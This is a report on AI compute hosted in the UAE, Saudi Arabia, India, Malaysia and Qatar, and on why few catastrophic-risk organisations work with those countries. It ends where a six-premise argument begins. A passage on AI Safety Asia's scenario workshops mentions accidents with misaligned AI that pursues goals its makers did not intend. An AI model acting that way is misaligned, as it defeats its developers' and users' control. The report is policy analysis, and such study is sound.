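# AI risk organisations and the countries that host AI compute: the Gulf states, India and others

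## Which countries host AI compute, and how much

In the AI industry, compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power them. Most of the world's compute is in the United States, and a smaller share is in China. A few other countries are building large AI data centres or have said they will. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have some of the biggest plans, and India, already a huge market for AI services, wants to host more compute. The two Gulf states also invest in American AI companies, and all three governments take part in international talks on AI. Few of the organisations that work on the worst outcomes of AI deal with these countries, and people in the field disagree about how much that matters.

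Developers use compute for training and inference. Training makes a model by running data through it, and for the largest models it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A compute host is any country outside the United States and China with large AI data centres built or under construction, whoever owns them. The best chips are American designs, so hosts often depend on an export licence, the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a foreign buyer.

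Catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the AI's own actions. An AI risk organisation is a research, policy, advocacy or funding body whose stated aims include reducing that risk. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models or study their dangers. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India are middle powers, meaning they have economic or diplomatic influence but no frontier AI developer of their own. The dispute about them is mostly about leverage, the ability to change what a developer or another state does by granting, withholding or attaching conditions to something it needs.

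A host country's potential leverage depends first on how much compute it has, and published figures on that are easy to misread. The industry measures data centres by electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. Governments and companies announce capacity years before construction starts. Many national totals also cover every kind of data centre, including those that store bank records or video, so they are a poor measure of AI compute.

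### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi is planned to have up to 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is a 1 GW cluster within the campus. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. When the partners launched the project in May 2025, they said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster.

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave that date on 26 October, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, from the same month, described the 200 MW as almost finished. Andrea Zanon, an adviser on geopolitical risk, wrote in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that it was unclear how far the work had got. None of the three reported chips in operation, so a cautious estimate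 of the site's working capacity in autumn 2026 is zero. It is also uncertain how much of the other 800 MW has moved beyond planning.

According to figures Zanon took from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, all the data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 for all purposes, an average draw of some 340 MW. Stargate UAE alone would use almost three times as much at full load, and the full campus would increase national electricity consumption by a quarter.

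After Iran named the site of the planned 5 GW campus as a target, the UAE began replacing it with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters story cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Large training runs work best when the chips sit close together, as Zanon points out, so 5 GW spread across several sites would be less useful to a developer that wants to train a frontier model. Inference suffers less from the split, because separate sites can serve separate users. The dispersed sites would therefore probably be used more for running models than for training them.

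Emirati companies also own compute abroad. Core42, a G42 company, is enlarging a site in New York State from 18 to 60 MW and has leased another 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much* (2026). This capacity counts towards the US total.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans run mainly through Humain, an AI company that belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The oil company Aramco holds 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain aims for 3 GW of data centres by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the company has also raised its 2027 target to 1.7 GW.

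The known building sites are much smaller than the targets. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on 1 September that Humain and the data-centre firm DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. DataVolt will own and operate the site. The first customer is Nebius, a Dutch AI cloud company, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Nebius would get that capacity in stages from the last quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. In Riyadh, Humain was still inviting bids in mid-October for another 100 MW, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) valued the contract at about $1 billion.

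Those two projects total 200 MW, or 300 MW with the Riyadh option, and the tenant for half of the Oxagon portion will not arrive until late 2027. The target of 1.7 GW for 2027 looks unachievable unless Humain has well over a gigawatt under way elsewhere.

Its chip orders are modest too. Nvidia is to supply about 6,000 of its B300 chips, drawing 14 MW, from the last quarter of 2026, for Humain's own cloud service. About 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips would follow from mid-2027 and draw 70 MW, of which Humain has set aside 50 MW for an unnamed American client. In November the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two loans. The smaller pays for chips drawing about 25 MW, and the larger for substations and lines that could feed 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips.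 A simpler explanation may be that Saudi Arabia can order substations, but not the chips, without US approval.

### India

India has far more data-centre capacity than Saudi Arabia has under construction, but no published total separates out the AI part. By mid-2026 India had nearly 1.8 GW in operation, up from about 375 MW in 2020, according to figures from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield in Mint's *The great compute buildout*. That is about 3% of the world's capacity, though India generates nearly a fifth of the world's data and has more than 100 million ChatGPT users. Part of the growth comes from Indian rules that keep financial and some personal data in the country, and would have happened without AI.

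India's data centres have more varied owners than the Gulf's. Microsoft commissioned a large data centre in Hyderabad in August 2026, Google is building what it calls an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon is expanding in Mumbai and Hyderabad. The Indian conglomerate Reliance has agreed to build and run a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar in Gujarat within two years and lease capacity to Meta to support its operations worldwide, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026). India's 2026–27 budget encourages such arrangements by giving eligible foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 when they serve customers abroad from Indian data centres.

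Larger sums are only pledges. The Adani Group has promised $100 billion by 2035 and Reliance $110 billion over seven years, according to Financial Express' *How India’s financial sector is powering a 12 GW data center expansion*. That article also puts Indian capacity at up to 12 GW by 2030, while the Boston Consulting Group expects 6 to 8 GW by then and 12 GW only around 2035. These forecasts for 2030 differ by 4 GW or more, so neither is much of a guide to how many AI chips India will host.

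### Malaysia, Qatar and other hosts

Malaysia's government cannot say what AI compute the country hosts. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the buyers. Some hardware also leaves the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. In *Geopolitics of AI*, its running collection of work, the research group Epoch AI takes this mismatch as a sign of large-scale smuggling, so import figures for Malaysia may overstate the compute that stays there.

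Qatar matters more as an AI investor than as a host of AI compute. Its sovereign wealth fund, QIA, is a known backer of Anthropic. No comparable figure for Qatari AI capacity has emerged, and Qatar is not among the ten countries in TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*. That ranking includes two other large hosts, South Korea with 3.0 GW and France with 2.0 GW.

TRG's ranking evidently counts sites that nobody has built. It credits the UAE with computing power equal to 23.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit for adding up different chip models, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The UAE's second place, with 6.4 GW, therefore reflects what is planned. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to go from about 2 GW of AI data centres at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031, with France holding 37%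 of that, but it assumes that developers will complete most of the projects they have announced.

| Country | Running | Under construction | Announced only | Owner | Operator | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | None confirmed at Stargate UAE (Oct 2026); all data centres drew about 340 MW on average (2025) | 200 MW of Stargate UAE, almost finished (Oct 2026) | Up to 800 MW more at Stargate UAE; 4 GW more in the wider plan, under redesign (Sept 2026) | G42, as builder (2025) | OpenAI and Oracle (announced May 2025) | OpenAI (2025) |
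| Saudi Arabia | No confirmed figure; 14 MW of chips due from Q4 2026 | 100 MW at Oxagon (Sept 2026) | 1.4 GW more at Oxagon (Sept 2026); 100 MW in Riyadh, at tender (Oct 2026); 3 GW in total by 2030 | DataVolt at Oxagon; Humain is commissioning Riyadh (Oct 2026) | DataVolt at Oxagon (Oct 2026) | Nebius, up to 50 MW, preliminary (Oct 2026) |
| India | Nearly 1.8 GW of all kinds (mid-2026) | Google in Visakhapatnam, Amazon in Mumbai and Hyderabad (2026); no AI-only total | 168 MW at Jamnagar (June 2026, due 2028); Adani and Reliance pledges of $210 billion (2026) | Reliance at Jamnagar (June 2026); elsewhere mostly the cloud companies | Reliance at Jamnagar (June 2026) | Meta at Jamnagar (June 2026) |
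| Malaysia | No reliable figure (Dec 2026) | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Government lacks a list of chip importers (Dec 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Qatar | No reliable figure (2026) | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Shares of the world's compute

The newest count of who has AI chips is Epoch AI's, from October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged (made into usable parts from finished silicon) in Taiwan, so customs records show where they go next (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). On that evidence, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Counted by number of chips, China's share is higher, about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

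That leaves roughly 18% for every other country, including the Gulf states, India, Malaysia, Japan, South Korea and all of Europe. This share has been shrinking. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the breakdown of Epoch's data in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter. All other countries, including China, shared the remaining 22% in that half-year. The host countries made their most ambitious announcements while the American lead was growing.

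Power use gives a rough estimate of the Gulf's share of AI compute. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 GW, according to an Epoch estimate reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would be just under 2% of that and the 100 MW at Oxagon just under 1%, even if both were running and all their power went to chips. The complete Stargate UAE would be nearly 10% of the January total. But it will not be complete for some time, and world compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year by Stanford HAI's count, so its eventual share will be a good deal lower. Europe 2031's forecast assumes that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will reach a combined share of about 11%.

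These shares show where the chips are, which is a poor guide to who controls them. Customers can use many large clusters remotely, for instance through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes of its own map of clusters. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of that is outside the United States. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. They divide the world into "producer states" and "dependent states". Their figure is eight percentage points above the combined American and Chinese share in Epoch's import data. The two figures come from different counts, so the gap proves little by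 itself, but it is in the direction one would expect if American companies own much of the compute in other host countries.

### What 35,000 chips amount to

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300-equivalent chips each to G42 and Humain.

Humain's order of about 6,000 B300 chips, the processor inside the GB300, corresponds to 14 MW of power, or 2.3 kW per chip including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 82 MW. This assumes that one "GB300-equivalent" is one B300. Nvidia also combines two B300s and a central processor in a single module, and if the approval counts modules, the 82 MW and all the power and speed figures below would double.

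The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put it at about 946 MW in September. Each Gulf company's allowance would fill less than a tenth of it, and the two together about 17%. For comparison, Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The allowance would not fill Stargate UAE either. The first 200 MW have room for some 86,000 such chips at the same rate. (A US rule of July 2026 has since let G42 buy without a licence, though only until April 2027.)

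The time to train a model follows from a simple division:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{training operations}}{\text{chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' rated speed that a real training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and because some fail. The inputs are these:

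- Chips: 35,000, on the assumption that the company puts all of them in one place and on one job.
- Operations per second: 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which is Nvidia's rating for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.
- Utilisation: 35%. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Running flat out for that long, the chips would have done about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The training took 3.8 × 10²⁵.
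- Training operations: 3.8 × 10²⁵ for that Llama model, from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and for a larger case 5 × 10²⁶, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

At 35% utilisation, the 35,000 chips do about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, training the Llama model would take a little over 14 days and training Grok 4 about 189 days. A site the size of Colossus 2 filled with the same chips could train Grok 4 in about 16 days, if spreading the work over more chips caused no loss of efficiency.

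Utilisation is the least certain input. At 50%, the two estimates fall to 10 days and 132 days. Lower-precision arithmetic would shorten them further, and faulty hardware or an interrupted run would lengthen them, but none of this changes the order of magnitude. Judging by hardware alone, G42 or Humain could use its 2025 allowance to retrain one of the strongest open models of 2024 in a couple of weeks. A leading model of mid-2025 would occupy every chip for half a year, and newer models may need more. Either company would therefore be well short of a frontier developer, even without considering whether it has the staff and methods.

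At full size, Stargate UAE would have 1 GW of power, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in September 2026. It would hold about 430,000 of these chips and could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 15 days. The UAE would then host frontier-scale compute, operated by OpenAI and Oracle.

Besides chips, the host countries have territory, money and votes at the United Nations, which might affect how AI develops. Their governments have legal authority over the data centres' buildings, power supply and staff, even where a foreign company owns the chips. Some hosts are shareholders in frontier developers. For example, EnterpriseAM lists MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, as a backer of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each host also has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States and China.

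## Who works with these countries on catastrophic risk, and why so few do

Many organisations work on AI policy in India and some do in the Gulf, but few of them work on catastrophic risk. The documented work on it in India is a small university course, some sessions at a summit and part of the output of a few research centres. Southeast Asia has one young non-profit that names catastrophic risk among its aims. Saudi Arabia and the UAE take part mainly through government nominees and state-backed companies, and their contacts with outside experts are less publicly documented. Two rough counts, one of organisations and one of grants, suggest that work on catastrophic risk is scarce, though both miss some of it.

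### Counting organisations

The Effective Altruism Forum is the discussion site of a movement whose donors fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted there in September 2025, lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research and 45 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. It estimates their combined staff at about 1,100 full-time equivalents.

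The list does not give countries, but it is well known where most of the organisations are based. No entry is recognisably Indian, Emirati, Saudi, Qatari or Malaysian. Five are Chinese: a research group at Peking University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the China AI Safety and Development Association, Concordia AI and the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence. Those five have 45 of the staff, or about 4%.

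The list's count of zero for the host countries is weaker evidence than it seems. The compiler searched with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited the organisations' websites. That method favours groups that describe themselves as working on AI safety. One reader replied that dozens were probably missing, and the list does omit AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, and the responsible-AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Because the list sorts organisations by home country, it also doesn't show any British or American group that works on India from its own office. The list is best read as showing that someone who looked hard for the field's organisations in 2025 found none in these countries.

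### Counting grants

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and it publishes many of its grants. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists 25 of them, several with 2025 in their titles. The 24 with published amounts total $27.9 million. The table sorts all 25 by the recipient's home country, whatever country the work is about.

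| Recipient's home | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | $14.0 million | 50% |
| United Kingdom | 3 | $8.9 million | 32% |
| Australia | 1 | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Several countries, or unclear | 5 | $4.5 million | 16% |
| India, UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The five unclear cases are Global Shield, Timaeus, Training for Good, ML4Good and prize money for a hackathon. ML4Good runs AI safety bootcamps in more than one country, so part of its $140,382 could pay for teaching in a host country without being counted here.

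These twenty-five grants are also a small part of what the funder has paid out. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, a separate programme has made more than 1,310 grants, totalling over $500 million, to support career changes, student groups, events and courses. Such grants are the most likely to reach a student or lecturer in Bangalore, but the published total is not broken down by country. The table therefore gives some indication of which institutions receive large grants, but very little information about individuals.

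At least one small grant has reached India. Open Philanthropy gave $7,000 to the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad for "Responsible and Safe AI Systems", a course taught by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, after inviting applications from people who wanted to develop university courses. Open Philanthropy's *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course* lists the grant under its work on global catastrophic risks. The funder paid ten times as much for improvements to FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for testing AI models.

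### India: AI policy under other headings

Foreign foundations spend far more than $7,000 on AI and digital policy in India, but for other purposes. The Gates Foundation committed $238,695 over 29 months for state-level "AI for Good" programmes in line with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme (Gates Foundation, *University of Chicago Trust*, 2024). The Ford Foundation's technology programme is giving a Delhi law school $900,000 over four years (Ford Foundation, *National Law University Delhi*, 2025). The MacArthur Foundation paid the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, $50,000 in 2026 for work that included a policy brief on AI for inclusion (MacArthur Foundation, *Observer Research Foundation*).

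Together with the Hyderabad course, these grants come to just under $1.2 million, and the course is 0.6% of that. The percentage is not a national estimate, because other grants surely exist and the Ford money covers digital policy well beyond AI. The grants do show that foreign funders can find Indian partners when they want to.

The Indian grant that overlaps most with technical AI safety research comes from Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. In 2025 it awarded more than $18 million over three years to 28 fellows, including Krishna Pillutla of IIT Madras, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin researchers win Schmidt Sciences AI2050 fellowships*. Pillutla works on privacy and on robustness, which is how well a model behaves on unusual inputs or inputs designed to make it fail. AI safety labs commonly study robustness too, but nothing ties his fellowship to catastrophic risk specifically.

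The Indian government funds its own safety research. In the second round of the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, it chose five projects on subjects including deepfake detection, bias auditing and security testing of generative AI. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a deepfake detector named Saakshya, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Selects Five Nationwide Projects to Strengthen Safe and Trusted AI*. Security testing could turn up dangerous capabilities as a by-product, while the other subjects concern fraud and discrimination.

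Indian think tanks do write about frontier developers. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore policy school, examines the leading companies' safety practices and finds that the companies usually choose speed when it conflicts with safety. It also concludes that international AI forums mostly let governments share concerns and seldom change anything. The law school that Ford supports ran a project on public participation in AI governance around the Delhi summit with the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and rights groups. They commissioned a briefing, Sengupta's *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (2026), which maps current debates. These groups have the staff and knowledge to work on catastrophic risk if they or their funders chose to.

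### Two sessions at the same hour in Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the latest in a series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park, Britain, in 2023. Two sessions on AI safety started at the same time, at 5 p.m. on 20 February.

One of them launched a network of research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Its title called this the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but the founders introduced it as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Urvashi Aneja opened the session. She runs Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, which founded the network with IIT Madras's responsible-AI centre, the Global Center for AI Governance, ITS Rio of Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch Observatory's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) gives its five projects for the first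 year:

- benchmarks that test AI models in languages other than English
- a classification of harms to women, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, with a study of effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools that give health information to clinicians

The new name suits these projects better than the old one. None of the listed projects deals with AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks or systems that escape human control, so the network falls outside the usual meaning of an AI risk organisation. Speakers did describe potentially fatal errors, but of a kind that injures one patient at a time. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation pointed out that the words for "waters have broken" in some local languages translate literally as "thrown away water", so a model could miss an obstetric emergency.

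The network could still be useful to an AI risk organisation. It wants to test deployed systems independently and to represent poorer countries in global talks. A group that can test a health chatbot in Tamil has some of the skills needed to test whether a model still refuses dangerous requests in Tamil. At the start, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission spoke in support of the network, and Microsoft promised infrastructure and data. Digital Watch Observatory's account doesn't give the network's budget, and Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the IIT Madras centre, said he was worried that several such networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the UN.

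The session in the other room was about catastrophic risk. AI Safety Connect, which Nicolas Miailhe founded to involve more of the world in frontier AI safety, brought together Singapore's and Malaysia's digital ministers, the head of the OECD, a World Bank vice president and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn called for AI companies to slow down until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be safe. Digital Watch Observatory's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) lists no Indian official among the speakers, but this means little because Singh was in the other session.

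AI Safety Connect did much more in Delhi that week. On the Tuesday it held a full day of panels, demonstrations and closed workshops, with a speech by the Dutch prime minister, and then held closed discussions with senior people from industry over two days. Its co-hosts were the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation. Sympathico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and Australia's Minderoo Foundation backed the work.

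The money and most of the programme came from abroad, and the Indian partner was an organisation that expands digital access in poorer communities. Its director, Osama Manzar, closed the panel by comparing AI safety with road safety, where the aim is to protect people from cars. AI Safety Connect meets twice a year, at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly. Its next summit meeting will be in Switzerland, so any lasting work in India depends on the people who stay there.

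A third event shows what it costs to reach officials. AI Safety Asia asked for $60,000 on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, to run a 55-minute session at the summit for ministers on "AI crisis diplomacy", or how governments should coordinate after an incident such as an AI-assisted cyberattack. The money would also pay for two or three closed calls afterwards and a short private memo. The organisers would count it a success if a senior decision-maker backed at least one proposal. Russell was to give the keynote. Two officials, from Singapore and Tajikistan, had confirmed, and other speakers were still pending.

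The request priced the session at $60,000, but it does not establish that the session took place or that anyone paid for it. That sum is about 0.2% of the total value of the 25 Open Philanthropy grants above, and close to the $59,400 that one Berkeley laboratory received among them. With about $40,000 more, AI Safety Asia would have held a reception for the new International AI Safety Report at the Canadian High Commission, together with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila.

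### Southeast Asia and Geneva

AI Safety Asia is the clearest case of an organisation in the region that works on catastrophic risk. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *AI Safety Asia (AISA)* lists Manila as its base and mitigating catastrophic risks as one of its goals. The organisation began with Southeast Asian countries that host less AI compute than Malaysia. Its pilot training scheme, described in Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*, is a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and civil servants, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia.

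Another of its projects builds scenarios of AI disruption, which officials use in workshops to draft response plans. According to Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025), the scenarios include AI arms races and accidents with misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

The only sizeable payment on record for AI Safety Asia came from Luminate, a foundation that usually funds media and digital rights. It committed $110,000 for twelve months through the DotAsia Foundation, enough to pay a few people at most. Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* (2025) classes this as work on "information ecosystems". Indian groups also get funding for their AI work through programmes on other subjects.

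Malaysia has done more than the other host countries to organise regional work on AI safety. During its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, it set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the AI Safety Connect panel that the network should outlast the governments that created it. He wants it to have enforcement capacity and people who can anticipate the next generation of risks. He described online fraud, scams and deepfakes as the immediate dangers. The network belongs to governments, so it is weak evidence of whether AI risk organisations work in Malaysia, but those organisations can send it their findings.

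Geneva is a cheaper place to meet many governments at once, since almost every state keeps diplomats there. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* lists, among related grants, $1,461,194 over two years to the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that works on how the UN system handles AI. That is more than 200 times the Hyderabad grant. Such work can reach Indian, Saudi and Emirati delegates without being counted as activity in their countries. The size of the grant doesn't show how much time the institute spends on each country's delegates, and diplomats in Geneva rarely decide the terms on which their governments host data centres.

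### The Gulf

The Gulf's main academic centre for AI is Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its best-documented recent outside grant is $1 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for language models in languages with little digital text, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *MBZUAI Secures $1M from Google.org to Narrow AI’s Language Divide*. The grant is unrelated to safety, but it shows that the university accepts foreign money for research on a specific subject, so a funder of catastrophic-risk research could at least offer it a grant.

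Companies have made the most concrete commitments in these countries. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body that trains its own models, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks from their most capable models and what level of risk they would consider intolerable. G42 published its framework in February 2025. These documents create work for outside experts who can test for dangerous capabilities, which gives AI risk organisations an opportunity to work with the signatories.

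A gap is harder to establish in the Gulf than in India. Emirati and Saudi AI policy runs through ministries, royal-court bodies and state-owned firms, which keep no public database of the people they consult. An adviser who spent a week in Riyadh would not appear on either of the lists counted above. The counts of zero for the UAE and Saudi Arabia therefore show only that the recognised AI risk organisations have no branch or major grantee there.

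### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a major scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI, including catastrophic ones. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the 30 countries that nominated members to the advisory panel for its January 2025 edition. Malaysia and Qatar did not nominate anyone.

India's nominee was Ravindran, the IIT Madras professor whose centre later helped found the Global South network. The Saudi and Emirati nominees came from their governments. Panel members advised on the report, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, so taking a seat committed a government to little.

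One practical benefit of the seats is that each of the three governments has someone whose job included reading the evidence on loss of control and weapons, so anyone who wants to discuss these risks in Delhi, Riyadh or Abu Dhabi has a person to ask for. Singh referred to the report at the network's launch and said that identifying the risks is not enough, because governments also need technical tools to test for them. He then talked mostly about language benchmarks.

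### Testing the explanations

The usual explanations for the gap lead to different predictions about where it should be widest. Some apply only to the Gulf, while others also apply to India. China is a useful comparison because the field has built up contacts there despite the serious obstacles foreign organisations face.

A language barrier can explain little of this, since Indian universities and think tanks publish in English and both sessions in Delhi were held in English. A lack of contacts is a more plausible explanation. The organisers of foreign-led events at the summit drew on much the same circle of people. Russell appears in the plans or programme of both AI Safety Connect and AI Safety Asia, and AI Safety Asia named AI Safety Connect as a partner for its ministers' session. Such a small circle will know few Indian academics beyond the handful who attend these meetings.

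Indian law complicates small foreign grants. An Indian non-profit needs official registration or permission to accept foreign donations, and since 2020 it has not been allowed to pass them on to another organisation, so a funder can't give one Indian partner a lump sum to distribute. This makes it harder to support a new group that has no registration of its own. The law hardly prevents grants to established institutions, which have received money from Ford, Gates and MacArthur.

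The UAE and Saudi Arabia leave little room for independent civil society. Neither allows political parties, and associations need a state licence. An advocacy group on the British or American model, which lobbies ministers and criticises companies in the press, could hardly operate there. This is a good explanation for the absence of Gulf campaigners, but it doesn't account for India, which has many advocacy groups, or for the absence of technical research, which a state university could do. Chinese organisations also work under close official control, and five of them are on the 2025 list.

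Worry about reputation is the hardest explanation to check, since funders who avoid a government for that reason seldom say so. A Western charity might well fear that a partnership with a Gulf state would look like approval of its human rights record, or that Gulf money would compromise the charity's independence. If this were the main cause, the shortage of partnerships should be much greater in the Gulf than in India. Open Philanthropy's published AI grants include no major recipient in either, so reputation can be at most an additional obstacle in the Gulf.

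The hosts' own priorities are a stronger candidate explanation. Indian officials want AI that works in Indian languages and helps with health care, farming and schools, and they describe safety in the same terms. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, argued at the network's launch that safety should include environmental damage, bias and misinformation. India has plenty of AI safety work by his definition, so the gap almost disappears, but it remains for research on mass death or loss of control.

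But funders partly shape the local agenda. The foundations that support Indian groups asked for work on inclusion, state-level AI programmes and digital policy, and the groups did that work. When a funder asked for courses related to global catastrophic risk, an Indian institute applied to run one. A single $7,000 grant is weak evidence, but it suggests some unmet interest. Singh also told the launch audience that people need protection from misuse and from the risks of frontier AI, much as an AI risk organisation would. Officials who say this give the subject low priority but have not ruled it out. At the other session, Tallinn gave the simpler explanation that most of the world does not yet understand how large the danger is.

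The location of the funders and their staff explains more than any of these. The United States and Britain received 82% of the money in the grants counted above. In *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Work in India and China* (2015), which describes a grant for the think tank's work in those two countries, Open Philanthropy said it concentrated on American policy because it knew the most about it and saw strong opportunities there. It added that it hoped eventually to support policy work elsewhere. The preference reinforces itself, because grants build expertise and contacts in the places that receive them, and the next round of grants then has better candidates there.

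Habit alone cannot explain why so few organisations work with India and the Gulf, because China is also far from the funders and is harder to work in than India. Yet the Safe AI Forum, with eight staff on the 2025 list, exists largely to bring Chinese and Western scientists together. No organisation on the list does the same for India or the Gulf, because most people in the field believe Chinese decisions directly affect catastrophic risk, and many of them doubt that Indian or Emirati decisions do.

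The same ranking affects how Washington sees the host countries. Of the 25 Open Philanthropy grants, the one whose title relates most directly to them is a $240,597 award to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, for work on AI chip export controls. Epoch AI's finding about Malaysia's trade figures also concerns chips on their way to China. Research of this kind treats host countries as places where American chips may be diverted. Analysts can study that using customs data and US regulations, with little need to talk to anyone in Kuala Lumpur or Abu Dhabi.

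## The case that host countries can influence frontier AI

Several researchers argue that the governments of countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates could affect catastrophic risk from AI, but disagree about how. Some want these governments to help write international rules. Others want them to open their data centres to inspectors, join in putting economic pressure on the United States and China, or bargain for protection.

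### The argument step by step

The full argument for working with host countries combines claims from several authors. In its strongest form it has six premises:

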